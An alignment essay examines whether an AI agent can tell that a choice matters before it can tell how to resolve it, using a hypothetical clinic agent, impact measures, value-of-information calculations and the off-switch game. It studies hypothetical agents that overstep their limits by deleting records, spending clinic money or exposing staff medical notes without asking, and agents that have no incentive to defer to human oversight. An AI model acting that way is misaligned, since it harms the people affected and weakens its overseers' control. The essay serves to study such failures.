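# Is It Easier to Detect That a Choice Matters Than to Know How to Resolve It?

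## What is the difference between detecting that a choice matters and resolving it?

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Researchers have long disagreed about how much of what people want a system has to take into account. Most requests are small, and a person who asks for help moving an appointment doesn't want to explain their whole morality first. But a capable system can carry out a small request in many more ways than the person had in mind, and some of those ways are terrible.

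Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this with an imaginary machine that produces any outcome its user specifies. A user whose elderly mother is inside a burning building asks the machine to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because people can't tell in advance which of their values they will need to judge how the machine produces the outcome.

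In a note he added in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay is about what a powerful system would have to want, not what it could predict or understand. That distinction matters here too, because a system may contain a value model, meaning an internal representation of what people care about and how much, without having human values as its goal. A con artist, for example, can understand what his victims care about without sharing their goals.

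Narrow alignment means getting an AI system to serve the limited, near-term wishes of its principal (the person or organisation it serves and can ask) without giving it the whole of human values as a goal. It is an attempt to get by with less than Yudkowsky thought necessary. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasted the narrow and ambitious approaches in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, published on Arbital, a reference site that collected early writing on the subject. An ambitious system learns a person's preferences about the very long term, thoroughly enough to carry on if the person died tomorrow. A narrow system learns that the person is trying to schedule something for Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, or wants to fix one bug without introducing others. It may correct mistakes the person would recognise as mistakes, but it does not start a wildly different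 short-term project, even if that would better serve the person's deeper values.

Christiano doubted that this would be enough forever, because people will eventually want machines to make plans that no human would have thought of. But he thought it would go further than it first appears, because people's short-term wants include staying in effective control of the systems they deploy, and a narrow learner could learn that too.

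Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, instead defined narrow value learning by its results. In *What is narrow value learning?* he wrote that the system behaves as people want within some domain, and nobody expects it to generalise to novel circumstances. A program that only imitates its supervisor qualifies. When a commenter pointed out that this differs from Christiano's definition, Shah replied that both were ways of pointing at the same thing. His version shows more clearly that narrowness comes in degrees. A program that learns what food someone likes is very narrow, one that works out their life goals and helps achieve them is much less narrow, and one that behaves well on every possible input starts to resemble the ambitious project.

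A system that is reliable only within some domain needs a plan for when it reaches the limits of that domain, and the usual plan is to ask the user. Christiano expected narrow systems to keep querying their users as circumstances changed. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article on AI systems that carry out orders of limited scope, says such systems might be easier to build safely than ones that pursue long-term goals by themselves, partly because they can query the user before and during a task. The article adds that this helps only if an ambiguous situation comes up and is "successfully identified as ambiguous".

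Seth Herd, who worked for about two decades on neural-network models of human thought before turning to alignment, has proposed a current form of the plan. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) proposes that developers make instruction-following, or what Herd calls "do what I mean and check", the central goal of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human ability across most mental work). The system works out what the person probably meant, forms a plan, and confirms the plan before doing anything the person might not have intended. Developers then don't have to specify human values precisely. Herd's model for the system is a good employee, who, if told to open a European division, would not sign leases before the boss had seen the options.

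A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd judged the approach harder than he had first thought, and also more likely to be the one developers try. In *Seth Herd*, an index of his own work that runs to September 2026, he still expects developers to stay with instruction-following. His 2025 essay describes the checking step as having the system predict the likely outcomes of "major requests" before it executes them. This requires some way to tell major requests from the rest. A good employee does that with a lifetime's experience of what bosses care about, and it is unclear whether an AI system could do it with much less.

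### Detection, resolution and reasons to ask

An example will help. The manager of a clinic tells an AI agent to free space on the clinic's shared drive. The agent has administrator rights and access to the purchasing account, and it finds five things it could do:

- clear a cache of temporary files;
- permanently delete an old folder;
- buy 30,000 euros' worth of extra storage;
- convert the archive to a smaller format with a tool it has never used;
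- move the medical notes that the clinic keeps on its own staff from a restricted folder on the full disk to a folder on another disk, which all staff can read.

Detection is recognising that a choice may matter enough to put to the principal. Resolution is working out which option the principal would want, or would endorse on reflection. An agent that detects such a choice can escalate it by stopping before it acts and asking the principal to decide. The agent can detect that the choice about the old folder may matter just by thinking that somebody might miss it. To resolve the choice, the agent would have to know whether the manager would rather have the space or the scanned letters inside, and perhaps also what she would say once someone reminded her why the clinic kept them.

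An agent can detect that a choice matters without knowing how to resolve it, and the reverse is also possible. It may recognize that the manager should decide what happens to the folder but have no idea what she will decide. It may also delete a folder that she would have told it to delete, without noticing that a wrong guess would have had serious consequences, and so look competent until it guesses wrong.

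How much detection matters depends on how well the agent can resolve choices. In the discussion under the same Arbital article, Christiano argued that a system that needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision will soon become impractical. He suggested a system that consults the human only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the human would have said. He claimed this system fails catastrophically only if its predictions are wrong or if a version that actually asked the human would also have failed. Yudkowsky (2015) answered that this seems true "so long as nothing goes wrong". For example, a person who gets one real question after 99 simulated ones has not experienced those 99 and may answer differently from someone who has. Perfect prediction would make detection unnecessary, but every system built so far sometimes predicts wrongly.

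Errors in detection also have different effects from errors in resolution. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, which ranks systems by how much they understand of their users, notes that a system that plans using a complicated model of the user is harder to train and more likely to break. The article suggests that the danger may be smaller if the model only flags suspicious plans produced by another process. A flawed value model used for flagging will let some bad plans through and hold up some good ones, but if it is used for resolution, it will produce bad plans itself. So the distinction would still have some practical value even if both tasks required the same knowledge.

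Agents have at least three kinds of reason to ask, and the dispute is really about one of them.

Sometimes the agent is missing a fact. Suppose a manager tells it to compress the X-ray folder, but there are two X-ray folders. The agent notices the gap in the course of the work, without needing a view about what is important.

Sometimes the agent has resolved a choice but lacks permission to act on it. It may be certain that new storage is the best answer and that the manager would agree, but it should still ask before spending 30,000 euros, because the money isn't its to spend. A written list of limits covers cases like this if it includes the relevant limit.

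Sometimes a choice matters because the stakes are high. The agent has the facts it can get, the access rights, and a decent guess about what the manager would want, but a mistake would be so serious that she would want a say anyway. People disagree about this case. Nothing in the instruction looks incomplete and no rule forbids the action, so the agent has to notice some other way that the choice is important.

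So evidence about one kind of asking carries over only weakly to the others. An agent that always asks which X-ray folder the manager meant may still delete the wrong thing without checking first. Permission lists are a partial exception, because a spending limit reflects someone's earlier judgement about what is at stake, and the agent can apply the limit without understanding that judgement.

### Missed cases and false alarms

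Detection fails when an agent doesn't escalate a choice that matters (a missed case) or escalates one that doesn't (a false alarm). An agent can easily eliminate missed cases by always escalating, or false alarms by never escalating.

An agent that always asks is also nearly useless. It sits at the bottom of the Arbital hierarchy, where the system has no understanding of human intentions and people must vet every effect of a task separately. If it is asked to cure a patient's cancer, someone may have to veto plans that remove the cancer but kill the patient. One level up, the system has a general notion of which parts of the world people consider significant, so it needs fewer rounds of questions to reach an acceptable plan. The agent at the bottom leaves its principal to detect which choices matter as well as to resolve them.

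Calling detection "easier" means nothing until someone sets an acceptable rate for each kind of error, missed cases and unnecessary questions. Suppose the clinic's agent makes 1,000 choices in a month and five of them matter. On a cautious setting, it escalates all five and 40 per cent of the other 995, so the manager gets about 403 questions. On a relaxed setting, it escalates four of the five and 5 per cent of the rest, so she gets about 54 questions and one case is missed. The cautious setting catches that case but adds roughly 349 questions, which would take her between eleven and twelve hours at two minutes each. Which setting is better at detection depends on how much harm the missed case would do. If the agent would have lost a folder of old stock photographs, she should take the relaxed setting. If it would have exposed a colleague's diagnosis, she may well prefer the cautious one.

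This arithmetic overstates the benefit of the cautious setting because it assumes that the manager reads question 403 as carefully as the first. Otherwise, the result is what the Arbital hierarchy calls the "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", where the system is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong, and the user has stopped checking. Past some point, false alarms cause bad outcomes themselves, because the manager approves escalations out of habit and asking makes no difference.

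In many settings, the principal's time limits how many worrying choices can be checked. The discussion beneath Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on AI systems that try to keep their side effects small, includes a hypothetical team of ten people who can each make four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day, or 440 checks in total. If the system ranks a catastrophic act as the thousandth most worrying item on its list, the act goes through unchecked, even though the system registered some danger. Detecting that a choice matters therefore requires ranking it high enough, relative to the others, that a person will check it.

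The claim that detection is easier than resolution roughly means that a system can keep both error rates at levels its principal would accept while knowing too little to choose well in the cases it flags. This could be true in a clinic that tolerates fifty questions a month but not in one that tolerates five.

### What coarse triggers catch, and the two positions

With little knowledge, the easiest way to detect that a choice matters is to use a coarse trigger, a simple test that makes the agent escalate any action that meets it. Three examples are that the agent cannot undo the action, that the action costs more than 1,000 euros, and that the agent has never done anything like it before. Applying these three to the clinic gives the following result.

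| Action | Irreversible? | Expensive? | Unfamiliar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a cache | no | no | no |
| Permanently delete an old folder | **flag** | no | no |
| Buy 30,000 euros of storage | no | **flag** | no |
| Convert the archive with an unfamiliar tool | no | no | **flag** |
| Move staff medical notes to a folder all staff can read | no | no | no |

(The table assumes that the supplier takes returns and that the agent keeps the original archive until it has checked the conversion.)

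The tests do reasonably well on the first four rows, even though they contain almost nothing about clinics or people. They allow the cache to be deleted without comment and alert the manager to the folder, the purchase and the conversion. If the folder turns out to hold only old printer drivers, one false alarm does little harm.

Moving the medical notes passes all three tests. It costs nothing, the agent moves files all day, and it can quickly move them back. But a receptionist may have read about a colleague's depression in the meantime, and moving the files back will not make her forget it. This may well be the action that matters most on the list, yet it sets off no more triggers than clearing a cache does.

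People who think detection is easier can accept this example and reply that an agent can catch the important changes without knowing which ones they are. It can flag a broad category of changes that includes everything people care about, along with plenty that they don't, and a broad category can be much simpler to describe than an exact one. The *Low impact* article suggests using a measure of impact in this way, to alert the operators to every large effect of a plan, sorted by size, and to help decide which features of the plan to query. The operators would then judge which effects matter.

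Their opponents hold that importance is itself value-laden. Arbital's *Value-laden* applies that term to any category that an agent could not reliably identify without a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires. The medical notes and the holiday rota are the same sort of object on the disk, but people mind others knowing what is in the medical notes. A commenter on Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* raised a version of this objection, arguing that a system cannot weigh a request's consequences for other people without understanding human values. Herd agreed that thinking through possible harms takes "at least a pretty good grasp on human values". On this view, a detector that catches the medical notes without asking the manager too many questions already contains most of a value model, and an agent that knows that much could have made most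 of the choices itself.

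## Why might detection need less knowledge than resolution?

An agent that lacks most of a value model can catch the medical notes only if doing so takes less information than the manager uses to decide about them. There are two main arguments that it can. One is about the length of the description a category needs. The other comes from decision theory and is about how much an agent gains by learning an answer before it acts.

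### A boundary that takes in too much

Yudkowsky makes the first argument in Arbital's *Value-laden*, the same article that explains why importance is so hard to define for a machine. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A system that predicts the world well has factual concepts for describing it, such as "serotonin", "file" and "read permission".
2. In those concepts, an exact description of the changes people care about would be long and full of exceptions. (People mind a small rise in some blood chemicals and not in others.)
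3. A much larger set of changes includes all the ones people care about, plus a great many they don't, and this larger set may have a short description.
4. The agent can make as few changes from the larger set as possible, and check the ones that remain with its operator.

If all of this holds, every change that matters either doesn't happen or reaches the operator, even though the agent can't tell which changes matter.

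A bigger set can be simpler to describe than a smaller one. Yudkowsky gives the example of a library that holds every possible book, which contains less information than a library that holds just one. Suppose each book is a million characters long, with characters drawn from a set of 32 symbols. A printer could produce the complete library from one short instruction to print every sequence of a million symbols. To print the one-book library, it would need the text of the book, which takes up to five million bits (fewer if the text compresses well).

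Side effects work the same way. If an agent could change 1,000 things and people care about 50 of them, in no particular pattern, it takes about 280 bits to tell the agent which 50, but only a couple of words to tell it "all 1,000". Patterns in what people care about would shorten the longer message, while exceptions and dependence on circumstances would lengthen it. Its length also depends on the concepts the agent starts with, and Yudkowsky's claim is about an agent whose concepts are purely factual.

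A category with a short description is also easier to learn from examples. Trainers who teach an agent the exact boundary will leave out some kind of case, and the agent will have to guess which side of the boundary that case falls on. An agent that reports every change doesn't have to guess, as long as it can represent the change.

The article applies the same idea to simulated brains. Engineers can't require a simulated brain to behave exactly like the biological one, because brains are probably chaotic, and whether a simulation is "good enough" depends on which differences people would mind. They could instead choose a broad set of brain properties and require the simulation to leave all of them undisturbed. The set may include any number of properties that don't matter, but psychosis has to disturb at least one property in it, even though nobody listed psychosis. Somebody still has to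 judge whether the set covers everything important, but the designers can do this once, in advance, so the agent doesn't have to do it for each action.

### What the extra changes cost

The complete library is easy to describe, but finding a particular book in it takes about as much information as the book contains. A broad boundary has a similar drawback. The agent no longer needs to know which 50 of the 1,000 changes matter, but if it makes all 1,000, the operator has to tell it which ones matter, one answer at a time.

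That is why Yudkowsky's proposal has the agent minimise changes before it checks the rest. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, develops a formal version. Their agent may change only those features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. It plans within those limits and chooses its questions to minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between how well it does and how well it could have done. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they aim for an agent that asks about as few potential side effects as it can before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

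This can save a lot of questions. Say the clinic's agent knows of 1,000 features that it has no permission to change. One plan for freeing disk space would change the backup schedule and the read permissions on a folder, and another would change only the archive's file format. Neither plan changes the other 997 features, so the agent doesn't need to ask about them. If it asks about the file format first and the manager says yes, it needs only that one question. If she says no, it asks about the backup schedule, and if she says no again, neither plan is acceptable.

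The burden of the extra changes therefore depends on how many forbidden features the useful plans would change. That number may be small for an agent tidying one disk, but almost any plan for setting up a European division would change thousands of things that nobody has given the agent permission to change.

Detection also depends on how finely someone has divided the world into features. An agent whose list included the position of every file on the disk would ask about nearly everything it did. With only "folders", "money" and "backups" on the list, it would ask rarely but miss changes to who can read each file. Zhang and colleagues' agent starts with a list of features, and writing a good one takes a fair amount of knowledge about what people might mind. The short description therefore isn't entirely free of human values. This doesn't defeat the argument, because deciding that read permissions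 might matter to somebody is much less work than deciding which permissions matter to whom.

### What an answer is worth

The argument from decision theory starts with an agent that already has some beliefs about what might go wrong. For each action it can work out an expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning the answer to a question, minus the expected utility of the best choice now:

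$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\max_a \text{EU}(a \mid y) \; - \; \max_a \text{EU}(a)$$

Here *q* is the question, *y* is a possible answer, *p(y)* is the probability the agent gives to that answer, and *a* is an action. The result can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The idea dates from the 1960s. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate the probabilities, and they subtract a penalty for asking from the result. Their agent asks only if the remainder is positive.

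Keeping the clinic's old folder is worth 0. Deleting it is worth 1 if nobody wants it and −200 if someone does. The agent estimates the probability that someone wants it at 0.001.

- If the agent deletes the folder now, it can expect 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 200 = 0.799. This beats keeping it, so an agent that couldn't ask would delete.
- If the agent asks first, it deletes the folder when nobody wants it and keeps it otherwise, so it can expect 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999.
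- Asking is worth the difference, which is 0.2.

So even though the agent is 99.9 per cent sure what the manager will answer, it should ask her as long as the inconvenience to her is less than a fifth of what the extra disk space is worth to her.

Many other beliefs lead to the same result:

| Probability that someone wants the folder | Loss if someone does | Value of deleting now | Value of choosing after an answer | Value of asking |
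|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.799 | 0.999 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.7999 | 0.9999 | 0.2 |

As long as deleting is the better guess, the value of asking is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. An agent could overestimate one of these a hundredfold and underestimate the other a hundredfold, and still ask when it should, because the errors cancel. The product doesn't have to be exact either. If asking is itself a loss of 0.02, the agent could underestimate the product ninefold and still ask the manager.

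With a loss of 200, keeping the folder becomes the better guess once the probability of that loss passes about one in 200. The agent then has the opposite reason to ask, which is that the manager might free it to do something useful. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula that covers both situations. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of the action's expected gain and expected loss. For the folder, these are 0.999 and 0.2.

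The agent needs only two rough totals to decide whether to ask. It doesn't need to know that the folder contains scanned letters, whose they are, or why the clinic kept them. To resolve the choice without asking, it would have to find out whether anybody wants the folder, which it can't learn from the totals, however precise they are.

The loss in this calculation includes the effort of putting things right. If the clinic could restore the folder from a backup, at a loss of only 2, asking would be worth only 0.002 and the agent should probably just delete the folder. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, likewise found that their agent asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers afterwards, and relied on the corrections instead.

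### Agents that calculate before they ask

A rough idea of the stakes is enough in a made-up example with two outcomes, and there is some evidence that it is enough in larger problems too. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes agents that plan a sequence of actions while still unsure how much the user values each step. The most successful method asked nothing about most of the possible steps, and up to eight questions each about a few "high impact" ones. It found a near-optimal plan in fewer than 50 questions, less than one for each unknown value. It needed further questions to prove this, but it could effectively eliminate regret while what the user wanted in general remained very uncertain.

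Dong and colleagues tested language-model agents on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, choosing flights and shopping online. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In the guessing games, the reward for a correct diagnosis was ten times the reward for correctly guessing an animal. But the experimenters chose those rewards, and the algorithm takes the utility function as an input. The result is good evidence that an agent that knows the stakes can ask more questions when they are higher. It does little to show whether an agent could work out the stakes for itself.

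In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent, a language model proposes several things the user might mean. It scores how well each fits the conversation and predicts how the user would answer a question if that meaning were correct. In one set of tests, the agent planned household cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. For users it had no examples of, it satisfied 49.5 per cent of the preferences, about as many as an agent that always asked, while asking roughly one eleventh as many questions.

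When the experimenters also showed the agent other users' preferences, its score on new users rose to 56 per cent. So an agent doesn't need a detailed model of its user to ask far fewer questions, but knowing what people tend to want helps. The stakes in the simulation were low and similar throughout, with no mistake much worse than getting the wrong kind of milk.

The same researchers compared this method with agents that ask questions to reduce their uncertainty, even when the answer wouldn't affect what they do. On ambiguous factual questions, using the model GPT-5.4-mini, those agents asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions for about the same accuracy. Being unsure is a poor sign that a choice matters. For example, the clinic's agent may not know whether the manager prefers folder names in capitals, but she may not care either way.

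Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method is short-sighted because it looks only one question ahead. Suppose the old folder might belong to either of two doctors, each with a 1 per cent chance of wanting it, and the loss is still 200. The agent should keep the folder for now, and should still keep it if one doctor says she doesn't want it, because the other might. Neither question is worth anything alone, so the agent asks neither, although two reassuring answers would let it delete the folder safely. The only harm from this mistake is that the disk stays full.

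### When the principal doesn't know the answer

The folder calculation assumes that the manager's answer is right. If someone wants the folder but the manager would approve its deletion half the time, asking is worth only 0.1. If she would always approve it, asking is worth nothing.

A person whom an agent asks for permission may give the wrong answer because she doesn't know something the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants an assistant's help deleting some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system its deletion code was made for. The right code earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code on the old system crashes the computer and loses 5 points, while old code on the new system fails and loses 1. If the assistant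 always asks permission without saying which code it has, the pair can average at most 1 point. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75.

Garber and colleagues also show that the human can safely make every decision if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. In practice, an agent has to choose what to report. If it asks "May I delete OLD_MISC_2?", the manager can answer well only if it also mentions the scanned letters. The agent has to do some more detection to know that the letters are worth mentioning, out of everything it could report about the folder.

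*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more general reasons why an agent might not defer to people. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but be unsure that it would learn people's actual preferences. The figure of 0.2 holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and expects a truthful, well-informed reply.

### The possibility the agent leaves out

In every row of the table, the agent assigns a nonzero probability to someone wanting the folder. If that probability were zero, deleting now and choosing after an answer would both be worth 1. Asking would then add nothing, so the agent would never ask, however bad it would be to delete a folder someone wants.

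Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational human has a positive incentive to wait for the human's decision if it is unsure whether its action is good or bad. If it is certain either way, the incentive is zero. If it is certain that the action is good but suspects that the human sometimes decides badly, it does better not to wait.

Even if the agent did ask, it couldn't learn from the reply, because Bayes' rule multiplies its earlier probability by how well the new evidence fits, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that asking has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. The need for authorisation can therefore still give the agent a reason to ask. If the clinic requires the manager's permission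 for every deletion, the agent will stop even when it is certain. But the rule has to cover the action, and the clinic may have no rule about moving files between disks.

An agent usually rules out a possibility by omitting it, and rarely by explicitly giving it zero weight. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model of the task includes no penalty for dirtying rugs. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent considers only the interpretations that the language model proposes, five of them in the question-answering tests. If what the user actually meant isn't among them, it gets no weight in the calculation.

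An agent moving the medical notes could make the same mistake. It may consider that someone won't find the notes in their new place, or that a link to them will break. Both problems are easy to fix, so it concludes that the choice isn't worth asking about. It has weighed those two risks correctly, but it hasn't considered that a receptionist might read about a colleague's depression.

One fix is to have the agent assume that actions carry some small chance of a serious loss it hasn't thought of, but that chance has to vary between actions. If it is the same for every action, the agent will tend to ask about all of them or none. With a 0.001 chance of losing 200, a question about clearing the cache is worth 0.2, and so is a question about the folder. If each question counts as a loss of 0.02, the manager would get one for each of the month's 1,000 choices. If the designers cut the chance to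 0.00005, each question would be worth only 0.01 and she would get none. Deciding which actions get a larger chance is roughly the job of a coarse trigger. For example, the designers could assume a greater chance of unforeseen loss whenever the agent can't undo an action. That would help with the folder but not with the notes, which the agent can move back.

### Which mistakes get checked

Herd gives a more practical reason to think that limited understanding can be enough for an agent. He argues that people can work with an instruction-following system to keep it aligned as it takes on more complex tasks. The system will sometimes misunderstand what they want, but if it checks before acting, they can correct it. A system that acts on its own model of human values gives them no such opportunity. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues that small flaws in a system's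 long-term goals can be disastrous if the system pursues those goals extremely hard, whereas safe instruction-following has much greater "error tolerance".

This is plausible for mistakes that a check would reveal. Suppose the manager tells the agent to clear out old appointment letters. She means letters more than seven years old, but the agent thinks she means more than one year old. If it tells her that it is about to delete 14,000 letters from before last October, she will probably notice the mistake, and no harm will come of it even though the agent badly misunderstood her. But if it treats the task as routine and goes ahead without checking, the same misunderstanding will destroy six years of correspondence.

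Fault tolerance therefore assumes that the agent tends to check the choices it has misunderstood. If it misreads 100 instructions in a year and escalates 80 per cent of them, whatever the cause of the misreading, 20 mistakes get through. But 30 of those misreadings might happen because the agent overlooks some human concern and so sees nothing worth asking about. If it escalates 80 per cent of the other 70, then 44 mistakes get through, including all 30 of those. Checking is least likely to catch the mistakes that come from gaps in the agent's understanding of people.

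In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd writes that having a system predict the results of major requests would help in proportion to how well it can predict them. That seems right, but an agent may predict a result correctly and still not mention it. For example, it could know that the move will let 30 more people open the staff medical notes but consider this a minor detail.

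Developers could require the agent to summarise every plan before it acts, so that the manager could look for problems herself. This would rely less on the agent's sense of what matters, but it wouldn't remove the difficulty. A complete account of a plan would be too long to read, so the agent would have to choose what to include, and it may leave out the permissions for the same reason it wouldn't have asked about them.

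### Combining the arguments

The broad boundary and the value of information partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An agent that tracks every change to files, money and permissions can list possible effects it would never have thought to worry about. It can then use the value of information to decide which ones to ask the manager about, so that the manager doesn't have to go through the whole list.

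Together they make a good case that an agent can know when to ask about an effect on its list even if it knows much less than it would need to decide well by itself. The agent can be unsure who would object, why, and how strongly, as long as it has a rough idea of the possible loss.

They don't explain where that rough idea comes from. Moving either the medical notes or the holiday rota to the same folder would let 30 more people read a file. If the agent expects the same loss from both moves, it will ask about both or neither, and the same goes for every other change of permissions that month. If it expects a much larger loss from moving the notes, it has already worked out that people mind colleagues reading about their health more than they mind colleagues knowing their holiday dates. It could misjudge the size of that difference by a factor of ten and still ask the right question. But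 a capable agent affects many things besides files, and it would need a similar rough judgement about each. Neither argument shows whether those judgements would add up to most of a value model.

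## Does judging what is important already require most of a value model?

People who think those rough judgements would add up to most of a value model usually argue in four steps:

1. A detector is useful only if it leaves most choices alone, because the principal can't look at everything.
2. To leave most choices alone without missing the ones that matter, it has to separate important changes from unimportant ones.
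3. Which changes are important depends on what people care about.
4. The detector therefore has to know what people care about, and that is most of what a value model contains.

The first step is hard to dispute. Yudkowsky illustrated it with a system that offers to free up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. If the system doesn't know that people value music, it has no reason to mention the music when describing the plan. Its designers could make it report every change to every file, but it would also report changes to its own working files, and the list would be too long for the user to read.

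The second step is weaker than it looks. A smoke alarm separates dangerous events from harmless ones fairly well by registering only particles in the air. It goes off for burnt toast and misses gas leaks, but people still find it worth having. It works because its designers knew what fires do to people and found an easily detected sign of fire. So somebody has to understand what is important, but that understanding doesn't have to be built into the detector. However, a smoke alarm guards against only one kind of harm. An agent that does many kinds of work needs a sign for each kind of harm it might cause, and whoever picks the signs has to think of the harms first.

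### Hormones, poison and a frozen brain

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends the third step with the example of a system whose operators want it to cure cancer without important side effects. A 5 per cent rise in the patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone probably isn't very important, but a 5 per cent rise in her serotonin is important if it significantly changes her emotional state. The two changes are the same size, so the system can't tell from size alone which one the operators would want to hear about. There are unlimited possible goals, each sensitive to different variables, and Yudkowsky concludes that a system can't work out by pure thought which variables people's goals are sensitive to.

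Much of the knowledge needed in this example is factual, though. A system that knows enough biology can predict that the serotonin will change the patient's mood and that the thyroid hormone will do very little she would notice. It then needs to know only that people care about their moods. Yudkowsky accepts that an advanced system could learn what each substance does to the body by studying biological data, but argues that it couldn't learn from the data which effects to avoid. He adds that "poison" means something like a substance that is bad for the person who takes it, and that people could disagree about whether vodka is a poison.

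When an agent orders drinks for a clinic's staff party, vodka is more of a problem for resolution than for detection. To detect that the choice matters, the agent only has to learn that people disagree about serving vodka, as it would learn any other fact about people, and it can do that without deciding whether vodka is a poison.

The frozen brain is harder to deal with. In this example, programmers teach a system which things are persons. They label Alice, Bob and Carol as persons, whom it must not kill, and rocks and shoes as non-persons, which it may damage if necessary. They aren't sure about chimpanzees, dolphins and the system itself, so they tell it to check with them if one of those comes up. They don't think to include a cryonically suspended brain, one preserved at a very low temperature in the hope of later revival. By many simple measures such a brain is more like a rock than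 like Alice, so the system may conclude with great confidence that it isn't a person.

These programmers had set up a category for doubtful cases and told the system to ask about them. It still doesn't ask about the brain, because it doesn't classify the brain as doubtful. A person would hesitate because somebody might wake up someday, but the system never needed to consider that to tell Alice from a rock. Anyone who does consider it also has a provisional answer, which is to leave the brain alone until they know more. So in this case, raising the question takes nearly the same knowledge as answering it. The system might also ask just because it had never encountered a frozen brain before, but that would be a reaction to novelty and wouldn't depend on any view about persons.

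### An exact detector and a rough one

Alex Turner, who worked for several years on impact measures (formulas that score how much an action changes the world or what can still be done in it), has given a more precise reason for the fourth step. In 2018 he wrote that a robust impact measure sensitive to human values would be as hard to build as an aligned system, because an agent that maximised the opposite of the measure would be aligned. He added that this assumes the measure indicates which direction is good. He no longer endorses the list of requirements in which he made this remark, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the list.

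A detector has to estimate how much is at stake in a choice, but it can leave the direction to the principal. This makes an exact detector's task only slightly easier, although the difference looks large.

Suppose the clinic can let only the manager open its notes on its own staff (A), let the doctors open them too (B), or let everyone open them (C). A perfect detector measures how much each difference matters to the manager, and gives the agent 10 between A and B, 90 between B and C, and 100 between A and C. These numbers are consistent only if B lies between the other two, so her ranking from best to worst is either A, B, C or C, B, A. Once she says that A is better than C, the agent knows her whole ranking and the size of every gap in it.

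The same is true of a million outcomes. If *V(x)* is how good outcome *x* is, a perfect detector gives |*V(x)* − *V(y)*| for every pair. Those distances determine all the values except for an added constant, which affects no choice, and which end of the scale is better. Learning which of two unequal outcomes is better would therefore turn the detector into a complete value model, at least for someone whose preferences fit on one scale.

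Now suppose that each of the detector's numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten. The gap between A and B might be anything from 1 to 100, the gap between B and C anything from 9 to 900, and the gap between A and C anything from 10 to 1,000. Any of the three arrangements could be the middle one, so the agent could no longer work out the manager's ranking from her answer about A and C. But the agent would still know that moving from A to C puts at least 10 at stake. If asking a question makes the manager worse off by 1, the agent has enough reason to ask.

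So the fourth step holds for an exact detector but not for a rough one. People who disagree about whether detection already requires a value model may be imagining detectors of very different accuracy.

### Shah's conjecture and Turner's replies

Rohin Shah made a more general claim in a comment on Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He thought it would be hard for an impact measure to have all three of these properties:

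- **objectivity**, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values;
- **safety**, meaning that it prevents any catastrophic plan;
- **non-triviality**, meaning that the AI system can still do useful things.

A measure can easily be objective and safe without being useful. Shah gave the example of an agent that can gain at most 1 by acting but receives a penalty of 2 for any action. The agent never acts, so it never causes a catastrophe. A penalty of zero for everything is objective and lets the agent work, but it isn't safe. A measure that contained a complete and accurate account of human values could be both safe and useful, but it wouldn't be objective.

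Shah wrote that he believed this, but that he hadn't given an argument strong enough for everyone to mostly believe it. When Turner objected, Shah restated it as a demand that designers be able to explain why the argument doesn't work against their particular measure.

His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. He wrote that if people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been catastrophic. The physical events would have been the same, so a measure that doesn't depend on values must give both cases the same score. It therefore either allows a catastrophe in the imagined world or forbids a harmless program in the real one.

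This would settle the matter if a measure had to be safe for every possible set of values. Any action would be catastrophic under some possible values, so the measure would have to forbid every action. Turner replied that people's actual values are less varied than that. For example, a low-impact system could beat people at games while leaving them able to defeat it by switching it off. Losing once would be a catastrophe only for people whose goal was never to lose, and Turner didn't think humans have goals like that. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, while more benign events don't. Shah agreed that his own example was a bit extreme and that designers could probably assume people have no such goals.

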